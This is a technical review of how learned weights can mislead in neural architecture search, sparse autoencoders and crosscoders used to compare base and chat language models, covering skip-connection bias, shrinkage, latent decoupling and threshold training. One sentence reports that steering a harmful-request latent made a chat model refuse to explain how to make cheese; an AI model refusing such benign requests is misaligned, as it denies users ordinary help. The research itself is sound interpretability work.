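Wang and colleagues' combined model gave skip connections the larger share even in several places where a convolution was better. They explain this without assuming that training went wrong. Their explanation starts from earlier findings about residual networks, which are image networks built around skip connections. Successive layers in these networks seem to refine one shared estimate. If so, swapping layers should do limited damage. Swapping cut a residual network's accuracy from 93.9% to 83.2%, while the accuracy of VGG, an older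 network without skip connections, fell from 92.7% to 9.8%. The DARTS combined model went from 88.4% to 81.1%, so it behaves much more like the residual network.

Now let m be the shared estimate that the layers are approaching. The skip connection has error s = x − m, and the convolution has error c = conv(x) − m. If the convolution has share p, the variance of the mixture's error is smallest at

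p = (Var(s) − Cov(s, c)) / (Var(s) + Var(c) − 2·Cov(s, c))

The operation with the smaller variance gets the larger share. For example, if the errors are uncorrelated and the variances are 1 for the skip connection and 3 for the convolution, the convolution's share is 1/4.

The skip connection has an advantage here because its output x is already the mixed result of earlier layers, all of which were estimating m. The convolution's output is a single contribution and tends to lie further from m. As the model improves, x moves closer to m, so the skip connection's share should grow. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the shares did widen as validation accuracy rose. But x is accurate only because earlier convolutions helped to produce it, and keeping the skip connection everywhere would remove those convolutions.

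The derivation assumes that both outputs have the same scale and that every place in a cell (the network's repeated building block) estimates the same m. The swapping experiment suggests that the second assumption is only approximately true, since accuracy still fell by seven points.

### Choosing by removal

Wang and colleagues instead propose selection by removal, which goes through the places in random order. At each place, it removes each operation in turn, measures validation accuracy, and keeps the operation whose removal lowers accuracy the most. It then deletes the others and trains the remaining model for a few epochs (passes through the data) before moving to the next place.

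The extra training alone might account for the fall in test error from 3.00% to 2.61%. To check, Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure but kept the operation with the largest share at each place, and the error was 2.85%. The extra training therefore explains about 0.15 percentage points of the improvement, and the change of criterion explains about 0.24.

They also tested whether the search needs learned shares, by keeping all the shares equal and then selecting by removal. Two of the search spaces come from *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019). One offers a skip connection or a convolution, and the other offers a convolution or an operation that outputs random noise whatever its input. NAS-Bench-201 is a public benchmark that records the accuracy of every architecture in its search space. The table gives test error on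 CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Search space | Largest learned share | Removal, learned shares | Removal, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 3.00 | 2.61 | 2.87 |
| Skip or convolution | 4.85 | 2.79 | 2.59 |
| Noise or convolution | 7.20 | 2.64 | 2.58 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 45.7 | 11.89 | 6.20 |

Learning the shares helped in only one of the four spaces, the original one. This is strong evidence against treating the shares as a measure of strength. In the original space, learning them may have helped by improving the combined model from which alternatives were then selected by removal.

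Removal also measures an alternative's contribution to the combined model in its current state. In the two-branch example, removing v after a has reached 0 changes nothing, so removal would also select u. Removal can correct a misleading weight when both alternatives have trained properly, but it cannot show how an untrained alternative might have performed with training.

### Rival explanations

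Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, attribute the preference for skip connections to how quickly they let the loss fall. They prove that, for a sufficiently wide network with fixed shares, each training step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ/4, where η is the learning rate and λ is a sum over paths through the cell. Each path contributes the product of the squared shares of its skip connections, times the squared share of a final convolution. Raising three skip shares on a path from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies that path's contribution by about 34. A search that updates α to reduce the loss quickly will therefore tend to raise the skip shares.

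This bound on speed assumes idealized conditions, but Zhou and colleagues also tested the prediction. They built cells entirely from convolutions, replaced 37.5% or 62.5% of the operations with skip connections, and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. Networks with more skip connections converged faster.

Zela and colleagues looked instead at the last stage of the search, which replaces each mixture with a single operation and so moves α away from the values that training found. Near a minimum with curvature h, moving a distance d raises the loss by about ½·h·d², so the same move raises the loss much more where the curvature is high. Across 24 architectures in one search space, they found a correlation of 0.867 between the largest curvature and the final test error. During the search, the validation error of the combined model kept falling while the architectures extracted from it got worse.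 In the search space with the noise operation, DARTS chose noise at five of the eight places in a cell.

In a space of only 81 architectures, all evaluated in advance, DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it after about 40 epochs. In another space, with skip connections and convolutions, stopping the search when the curvature rose sharply cut the average error from 4.42% to 3.41%.

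The correlation does not show that curvature causes the error. Li, Ning and colleagues (2022) found in *Enhancing the Robustness, Efficiency, and Diversity of Differentiable Architecture Search* that test error also rises with the proportion of skip connections, so a drift toward skip connections could cause both the curvature and the error. Attempts to find flat regions have had mixed results. *Architecture-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports general improvements from its own method, but notes that an earlier method with a similar aim did not improve performance significantly.

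The three explanations are compatible, since one concerns early training, another the trained mixture, and the third its conversion into a single architecture. The removal results suggest that the variance argument is an important part of the explanation. Removal recovered good architectures from combined models trained in the ordinary way, so the useful convolutions must have been present and at least partly trained. The widening gap between the shares is weaker evidence for the variance argument, because an early lead that reinforces itself would also widen the gap.

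*DropNAS* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2022) also gives direct evidence that alternatives that learn slowly are at a disadvantage. It found that convolutions with large filters often received low weight in the combined model but usually did better than smaller ones when trained separately. The paper calls the feedback between low weight and small gradients the Matthew effect, after the biblical remark that those who have will receive more.

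More recent work shows that even a small head start can matter. Zhou, El-Khamy and Song (2025), in *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation*, gave the skip connection an initial α of 0.1 and the other four operations 0, so the skip connection started with a share of about 0.216 and each of the others with about 0.196. They trained only the network weights for 15 epochs before letting the choice parameters change. Neither DARTS nor Beta-DARTS, a later variant, overcame the skip connection's lead, although a convolution was known to be the best choice.

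Their own method did recover. In its default form, it adds the average of all the α values to the loss, with a coefficient that grows during the search. Lowering every α by the same amount leaves the softmax shares unchanged, so under plain gradient descent the added term would have no effect on them. But the α values are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. A large gradient common to all the parameters makes their steps nearly equal, so the method probably works mainly by slowing the change in the shares, which gives the convolution more time to learn.

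In *MIDAS* (2026), DARTS again selected many skip connections when the search ran for 100 epochs, while a variant whose mixing weights depend on the input remained stable.

### Bad stopping points in sparse dictionaries

In sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders, many latents compete to explain the same activations, and here too a latent can lose its gradient. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The dictionary has two latents, and only the more active one may fire on each input. Suppose the first latent fires with strength 1 on both features and adds (½, ½) to the output, while the second never fires.

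The squared error on each feature is (½)² + (½)² = ½, so the total is 1. A correct dictionary, with one latent for each feature, would have an error of 0. But the decoder is already the best for this encoder, and the encoder is the best for this decoder as long as the first latent keeps firing on both features. The second latent gets no gradient because it does not fire, and a small change to its weights would not make it more active than the first latent on either input. Training therefore stops with one latent that mixes the two features and one that is dead.

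Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum, because no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the loss. They prove that one exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among the latents that leaves at least one latent covering several features. The proof uses an approximate loss that treats features as occurring one at a time, and it does not establish how often training ends at such a point.

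Resampling, a common remedy, restarts dead latents in directions that the dictionary reconstructs poorly. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that resampling lowered the final loss. This fits the theory, although extra working latents could lower the loss for other reasons.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that the loss of an ordinary SAE can have exponentially more local minima than the loss of a variant that adds noise to the latents, because the noise smooths some of the minima away. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data and found many latents that fired extremely rarely when the SAE could use only about 15 latents per input. This happened even with an auxiliary loss meant to revive dead latents, which suggests that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima.

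Training can produce a wrong dictionary because it stops at a poor local minimum or because the objective itself favours a wrong answer. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows the second problem in SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active on each input. It proves that if this number is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training would leave it even if it started there. A better optimizer or starting point would therefore not help. Tang and colleagues show that some dictionaries reach almost zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the true features, so a low loss does not rule out either problem.

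When one latent in a crosscoder or SAE appears to serve a given model or layer and another does not, the division may depend on which latents happened to learn first. Repeating the training with other seeds can reveal this unless all the runs share the same bias, as they do when training consistently favours skip connections.

### Remedies and what they cost

DARTS starts all its α values at zero, so every operation begins with the same share and gets a useful gradient. The two-branch example also began with equal shares, with a at 0.5. But a skip connection has an early advantage over a convolution because it works immediately, while the convolution starts from random weights. Starting with branches already trained to a similar level would be fairer, but this requires the separate training runs that the combined model was supposed to avoid.

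An option that needs less compute is a warm-up, which freezes the choice parameter while the alternatives train. *Exploiting Operation Importance for Differentiable Neural Architecture Search* (Xie, Zhou and Kung, 2019) uses a 20-epoch warm-up to balance convolutions against operations that have no learnable parameters. In the two-branch example, freezing *a* at 0.5 for nine steps brings *v* above 0.8. If we then release *a*, it rises to about 0.6 instead of falling to 0. But if we continue the warm-up until *v* stops changing, *v* reaches 1.2, the output is exactly 1, and *a* stays at 0.5 after release because no error remains to change it. The final value of *a* therefore depends on the length of the warm-up, and neither value shows that *v* alone could fit the target exactly.

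Training the alternatives one at a time avoids this co-adaptation. *BETANAS* (2019) picks operations uniformly at random when it updates the network weights, and uses the learned choice only when it updates the choice parameters. If v trains alone in the example, it approaches 1, and a then rises to 1 as well. In a deep network, however, training one alternative at a time is unstable, because each layer's inputs change as the selection changes.

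Branch dropout switches off a random subset of the alternatives at each training step. In *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), it reduced the skip connections in the main cell from eight out of eight to four, and test error fell. Hong and colleagues dropped each operation with probability 0.074 and cut the average error over eight runs from 2.90% to 2.58%. Much higher rates, equivalent to training one or two operations at a time, gave worse results, so the rate needs tuning.

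With dropout, the correlation between an operation's α and its accuracy when trained separately was 0.902 at one place in the cell and 0.352 at another. An earlier study reported 0.2 for DARTS. Each of the new correlations is based on only seven architectures, and the difference between the two places shows that dropout does not make the learned values reliable everywhere.

Training the choice parameter on separate data keeps it from favouring an alternative that has merely fitted the noise. *DARTS* holds out half of the training images for this purpose, which leaves half as much data for training the network weights. The simpler version of this method had an error of 3.00%. The error was 3.56% when *DARTS* instead trained the choice parameter and the weights simultaneously on all the data, and 4.16%, worse than random search, when it updated them in turn on all the data. Hong and colleagues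 did not split the data and still obtained 2.90% without dropout, so the benefit of splitting seems to depend on other details of training. Held-out data also do not correct for a head start, since an undertrained branch performs badly on new examples too.

The last common remedy is annealing, which gradually turns the soft mixture into a hard choice. It divides the α values by a temperature T before the softmax and lowers T during training. Xie and colleagues lower it from 5 towards 0. Annealing reduces the damage from replacing the mixture with one alternative at the end, because the model has already adapted to using that alternative. But lowering T also magnifies any lead. With two alternatives whose α values are 0.1 and 0, the first has a share of 0.505 at T = 5, 0.525 at T = 1, 0.73 at T = 0.1 and more than 0.999 at T = 0.01. A final weight close to 1 may therefore reflect the temperature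 schedule and a small early advantage, even if the data barely distinguish the alternatives.

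## How a sparsity penalty can create a false difference: crosscoder decoder norms

Crosscoders that compare two versions of a language model are a well-documented case of a loss that favours the wrong value. Developers train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data, such as conversations) to produce a chat model. Researchers want to know which concepts fine-tuning added.

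A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one activation f for each latent. If b and c are the latent's decoder vectors for the base and chat models, the reconstructions are, apart from constant offsets,

base activation ≈ Σ f·b

chat activation ≈ Σ f·c

where the sums run over all the latents. The decoder norms |b| and |c| are the choice parameter.

### Three clusters and their first interpretation

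In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Comparing each latent's two decoder norms revealed three clear groups: base-only, shared and chat-only. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, which Lindsey and colleagues took to represent concepts learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. They called the results very preliminary and found most of the model-specific latents hard to interpret.

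A common way to compare the norms is the relative norm difference,

Δ = ½·(1 + (|c| − |b|) / max(|b|, |c|))

which is 0 for a latent that only the base model uses, 0.5 for equal norms and 1 for a latent that only the chat model uses. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. They then asked whether a chat-only latent really represents something absent from the base model.

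Their doubt came from the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues adds

λ·Σ f·(|b| + |c|)

to the squared reconstruction error. The norms have to be in the penalty, because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking f and lengthening the decoder vectors. But the penalty then also pushes down the quantities that researchers use as evidence.

### Complete shrinkage

Consider one latent in one model. Suppose a concept is present with strength s, and the latent has activation f and decoder norm d. If nothing else represents the concept, its share of the loss is

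½·f²·(s − d)² + λ·f·d

The slope with respect to d is −f²·(s − d) + λ·f, which is zero at d = s − λ/f. A norm cannot be negative, so the best value is

d = max(0, s − λ/f)

The penalty subtracts the same amount from both models' decoder norms, so the smaller norm reaches zero first. For example, if the concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and f = 1, the base model's norm reaches zero while the chat model's is still positive.

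| Penalty λ | Chat norm | Base norm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The concept already passes the cut-off of 0.9 at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.4 it looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at 30% of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this effect complete shrinkage. The base model's activations still contain the concept, but its share ends up in the reconstruction error.

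More data would not help, because if the concept appears on twice as many inputs, both terms of the loss double and the best norm stays the same. Repeating the run with other seeds would not reveal the problem, since the minimum is in the same place every time. L1 penalties also shrink latents in ordinary SAEs, where refitting the activation sizes closed 91% of the reconstruction gap in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026). In a crosscoder, shrinkage can make a concept that two models represent to different degrees look as if only one of them represents it.

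The result depends on penalizing the sum of the two norms. The penalty could instead use the length of the two concatenated decoder vectors, λ·f·√(|b|² + |c|²). In the example with λ = 0.4, this version multiplies both norms by about 0.62, giving 0.62 and 0.19, and leaves Δ at 0.85. Lindsey and colleagues considered this penalty and found it more efficient at trading reconstruction error against the number of active latents. They recommended it only where finding model-specific latents is unimportant. In a later Anthropic note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues state that the summed penalty encourages exclusive latents and that the joint penalty does not produce them.

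The sum is a reasonable choice because a concept that is truly absent from the base model may still overlap slightly with other things the base model represents, and a penalty that removes small norms removes these traces. But it also removes real concepts that the base model represents weakly. The three clusters do not show that the penalty created the difference, since they can appear whether or not the chat-only latents are genuine. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models with known shared and exclusive concepts, and the crosscoder produced three clusters there too.

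### Latent decoupling

The second problem can arise even if the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose it has strength 1 and the same direction in each. It is active in both models on 80 inputs, only in the chat model on another 10, and only in the base model on another 10. A clear description would use three latents, one for each case. Ignoring shrinkage, the sparsity penalty for these latents is 2λ on each of the 80 shared inputs and λ on each of the other 20, for a total of 180λ.

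A crosscoder can produce the same reconstructions with only two latents. One writes only to the chat model and fires on the 90 inputs where the chat model has the concept, and the other does the same for the base model. Each adds 90λ to the sparsity penalty, so the total is again 180λ and the loss is identical. But the relative norm differences are now 1 and 0, with no shared latent, even though the chat-only latent reflects a real difference on just 10 of its 90 inputs. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

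The loss does not identify the decoder norms, in the sense used earlier for mixing weights. When the dictionary size is limited, training can even favor the misleading version, because that version frees a latent for another concept.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in an L1 crosscoder in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). These pairs include only about 3% of the chat-only latents, but the search would miss chat-only latents whose concept is represented by a combination of several base latents. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly fired in different contexts. These pairs may reflect a real change in when the models use a concept, but they do not show that the chat model has a concept the base model lacks.

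Decoupling may also help to explain a puzzling symmetry in Anthropic's results. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Their basic simulation did not reproduce this symmetry, but it appeared when they let the same concept switch on at partly different times in the two models.

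### Testing whether the base model has the concept

Latent scaling, the test that Minder and colleagues developed, ignores the base decoder norm. It takes the latent's output for the chat model, f·c, and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations h. The solution is the least-squares formula for a mixing weight, with one alternative set to zero:

β = Σ h·(f·c) / Σ |f·c|²

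The sums run over inputs. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives a second β. The ratio of the base β to the chat β is near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for a concept equally present in both models.

Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio for two other targets to tell the two problems apart. The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high under complete shrinkage because the base model's share of the concept is left over. The reconstruction ratio uses each model's reconstruction. It is high under latent decoupling because other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model. The values for the examples above are as follows.

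| Chat-only latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage, true strengths 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, 80 of 90 inputs shared | 0 | 0.89 |
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the chat decoder has shrunk to 0.6, so the two fits are 0.3/0.6 and 1.0/0.6. The shrinkage cancels in their ratio, which gives the true relative strength. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The first two latents fail this test.

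Latent scaling can also miss a concept that the base model represents. It measures the base model only along the chat model's direction, so if the base model represents the same concept in a different direction, the ratio is too low. A cosine similarity of 0.5 between the directions would halve the ratio, and perpendicular directions would make it zero. A low ratio therefore shows that the base model lacks this representation, though it may still have the concept.

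### The same norms under a different loss

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on an average input. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which does not penalize size. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n·k latent activations with the largest values of f·(|b| + |c|) and sets the rest to zero.

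This removes the constant pressure to shrink the norms, so a base norm of 0.3 is no longer pushed toward zero. It also discourages decoupling, which takes more activations. In the example with 100 inputs, the clear description needs 100 activations, one per input, while the decoupled pair needs 180.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Minder and colleagues counted a chat-only latent as false if its scaling ratio was above 0.6, which was true of 67.1% of those in the L1 crosscoder but only one in the BatchTopK crosscoder. To compare equal numbers, they also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. Of these, 979 were convincingly chat-only, with both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 crosscoder.

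They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models, including two where the fine-tuning was narrower.

| Models compared | L1: labelled as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled as new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
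| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK than they may seem. A method that labels nothing as new produces no false positives, but it could also be missing real changes.

In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm difference correlated strongly with both scaling ratios (0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio). But all three measures come from the same dictionary, so Minder and colleagues also tested the effects on the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat model's version of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between these predictions and the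 chat model's usual ones. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If the selected latents matter for chat behaviour, adding them should reduce the divergence.

The test used 512 conversations and the same 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, ranked by Δ. On nine tokens near the start of the response, where the models differ most, the top half of the BatchTopK latents cut the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder contained useful latents. Using all the latents cut the divergence by 78% for both crosscoders.

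Decoder norms were therefore informative under only one of the two losses, although the models and the formula were the same. Neither reconstruction quality nor the dictionary's total effect on behaviour would have revealed this. The test supports using Δ to rank BatchTopK latents, but it provides less evidence about the cut-off of 0.9, because only 134 of the 3,176 latents were above it.

Many of those 134 had clear meanings, such as false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. One responded to requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues added it artificially, the chat model at first refused to explain how to make cheese.

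Minder and colleagues analysed only middle layers of fairly small models and concentrated on chat-only latents. Both crosscoders also left out much of what distinguishes chat behaviour. Over full responses, replacing the base model's reconstruction error with the chat model's reduced the divergence slightly more than replacing all the latents did. Minder and colleagues ask whether crosscoders are needed to find chat-specific concepts if latent scaling can find them in other dictionaries. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses a version of latent scaling to place each latent on a range from weakened to strengthened by fine-tuning, instead of labelling it as old or new.

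### BatchTopK has the opposite bias

BatchTopK replaces the sparsity penalty's bias with a bias toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model. Its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. They also tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it increased decoupling and did not increase the number of genuine chat-only latents.

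Competition among concepts for a limited number of latents affects L1 crosscoders too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated concepts. Their simulation showed the same pattern when the dictionary had too few latents for all the concepts, but not when it had plenty. An exclusive latent helps reconstruct only one model's activations, so it must be useful on more inputs than a shared latent to reduce the loss as much. They reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and applying only a tenth to a fifth of the usual sparsity penalty to those latents.

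Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve some latents for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder fixes the other model's decoder vector at zero for these latents, so they are exclusive by design rather than as a result of training. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, but usually also produced more false positives. Because the design imposes the zero norm in a dedicated latent, that norm is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

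To test exclusivity independently, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each latent's decoder vector. They scored a latent as less exclusive if adding the transferred vector changed the second model's text in the same way as adding the original changed the first's. Dedicated latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored as more exclusive than those an ordinary crosscoder selected by norm, but most dedicated latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Across three seeds, a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen every time, and one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that the Qwen result shows only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's representation, and that Llama may still represent the concept.

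A penalty can still affect the result in this design. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5 3B with a version that had learned to call software tools. Passing the second model's activations through a dedicated feature crosscoder improved its choice of tools by 34.8 percentage points when each model had exclusive use of 5% of the latents. With a penalty on the exclusive latents, the improvement fell to 25.8 points. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushed information about tools into the shared latents, but the fall is also consistent with some of that information being lost.

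The bias towards shared latents matters most when fine-tuning changes little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on narrow tasks, such as hiding a secret word or believing a false fact. The resulting changes are rare and small, so they contribute little to the reconstruction error, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders tend to use their active latents for other features. Kassem and colleagues added a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and allowed only non-shared latents to reduce it. They used relative decoder norm only to select candidates, keeping the top three non-shared latents for each model. Their evidence came from testing whether adding or subtracting each one changed the model's behaviour as expected.

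*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) still uses decoder norms to label latents as base-only, shared or aligned-only. It combines a limit on the number of active latents with a small L1 penalty, and fits the thresholds between labels to each run. Fitted thresholds can separate the clusters more cleanly, but they cannot correct for separation that the penalty caused.

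### When fine-tuning changes how a model uses a concept

Fine-tuning may leave a model's concepts unchanged but change which inputs activate them. A crosscoder can't show this directly because it computes one activation for both models. Minder and colleagues list this as an important limitation. For crosscoders that span several layers, *fmxcoders* (2026) supplements decoder norms with a measure of how much a latent's activation changes when one layer's information is removed.

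Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, addressed the problem in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own text. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on the teacher and on the student before and after distillation. Each latent's decoder norm for the student was almost the same before and after distillation, which might suggest that distillation had changed nothing.

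Feeding each student's activations into its own part of the encoder would not reliably show which latents fire for that student, because the encoder's two parts are not identifiable. The students' activations differ by only 7 to 12% of their size, so the encoder's output depends almost entirely on the sum of the two sets of weights. If both students have an activation of 1, weights of 3 and 1 give the same result as weights of 2 and 2. Yu and colleagues found that training determined the sum but left the difference close to its random starting value. The latents that fire for one student alone would therefore depend partly on the initialization.

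The solution, called the swap readout, puts the same student's activations into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's activations fixed, so only the sum of the weights affects the comparison. With one teacher, a latent that fires on the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after distillation, close to the 34% reduction in the teacher. More than 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%, and none appeared or disappeared.

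Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation changes how the student uses existing concepts but adds no new ones. A related experiment gives some causal evidence that changes in use affect accuracy. They measured how an extra round of training before distillation changed the use of each latent, then imposed those changes on a student trained without that round. Its accuracy rose close to that of the student with the extra training. Applying the same changes to shuffled latents had no such effect.

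The claim that nothing new appeared is less certain. BatchTopK favours shared latents and can miss small changes, and the swap readout can only track concepts already in the dictionary. Yu and colleagues also found no new latents after the extra training on text written by the teacher, but they cite *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) as finding that training on a stronger model's solutions did add some. They attribute the disagreement to the different training text, but the earlier study also trained its crosscoders with a sparsity penalty instead of BatchTopK. Training both kinds of crosscoder on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the loss.

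## Gates, thresholds and learned exponents in sparse autoencoders

The L1 penalty that can shrink a crosscoder's decoder norm to zero also makes activations too small in ordinary SAEs. Designers have responded by learning more of the sparsity settings during training, such as when each latent turns on or how many latents an input may use. Many of the learned values depend mainly on the penalty, the units or a budget that the designer chose, even though they can look like measurements of the language model.

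### Gated SAEs

In a standard SAE, a single number determines both whether a latent is on and how much it contributes. The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many latents are on, but it also shrinks the activations of those that are, as it shrinks decoder norms in crosscoders. With a loss of (s − f)² + λ·f, a concept of strength s gets an activation of only s − λ/2.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two jobs. For each latent, a gated SAE computes

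gate: π = w·x + b_gate

size: m = e^r·(w·x) + b_size

activation: f = m if π and m are both positive, otherwise 0

where x is the language model's activation minus the decoder's offset. The gate and the size share the direction w, but each has its own offset, and r adjusts the scale. The gate is open when m is above b_size − e^r·b_gate, so a gated latent is equivalent to a JumpReLU latent with that threshold.

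The gate is a step function, so its slope is zero and the reconstruction error cannot train it directly. The loss therefore has three terms:

- the squared error of the reconstruction
- an L1 penalty on the positive part of π
- the squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive part of π as the activation

The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gates without changing the decoder vectors. The L1 penalty no longer applies to r or b_size, so they can fit the correct magnitudes.

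The gate itself still depends on the penalty, because b_gate gets its gradient only from the last two terms, which together form an ordinary L1 problem. If π could take its best value on every input, it would again be s − λ/2, and the gate would stay shut whenever s was below λ/2. A concept of strength 0.4 would open the gate at λ = 0.5 but not at λ = 1, so a closed gate is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

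Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and standard SAEs on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents so that both kinds took the same compute to train. They measured fidelity by how well the language model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its own activations. At many of the places they tested in the models, gated SAEs needed only about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. Gated SAEs also produced reconstructions of about the right size, while standard SAEs made them too small.

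Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of the gain of gated SAEs over standard SAEs came from removing shrinkage. They took trained standard SAEs, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for the size of each latent. This removed the shrinkage and gave the SAEs the same architecture as gated SAEs, but it produced only a small part of the gain. The rest seems to come from better directions, which a correction after training cannot provide.

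The L1 penalty may still be the cause, since it can distort directions as well as sizes. Performance fell when the second, penalized reconstruction was allowed to change the decoder. Standard SAEs also have many weakly active latents, which add to the count without improving the reconstruction much, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these might close some of the gap. The ablations covered only a one-layer model. In the refitting experiment mentioned earlier, by contrast, shrinkage accounted for most of the problem.

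"Better directions" here means better for reconstruction. Human raters found gated latents about as interpretable as standard ones, with a mean advantage of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 and a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. Even a clear advantage on common evaluations would be limited evidence that the directions match those the language model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

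### What a learned threshold measures

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU thresholds directly, with the loss

squared error + λ·(number of active latents)

For any one input, a small change in a threshold θ almost never changes which latents are active, so the slope of the loss is zero. But the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold turns the latent off on the few inputs just above it. The slope of the average loss is

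(E − λ)·p(θ)

Here E is the average increase in squared error from turning off the latent for inputs at the threshold, λ is the resulting decrease in the sparsity penalty, and p(θ) is the density of inputs at the threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope using only the inputs for which the latent's value before thresholding falls in a narrow window around θ. Narrowing the window reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer inputs fall inside it. They used a width of 0.001 for activations with a mean square of 1. On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs with the same number of active latents, and at least as well as TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents on each input.

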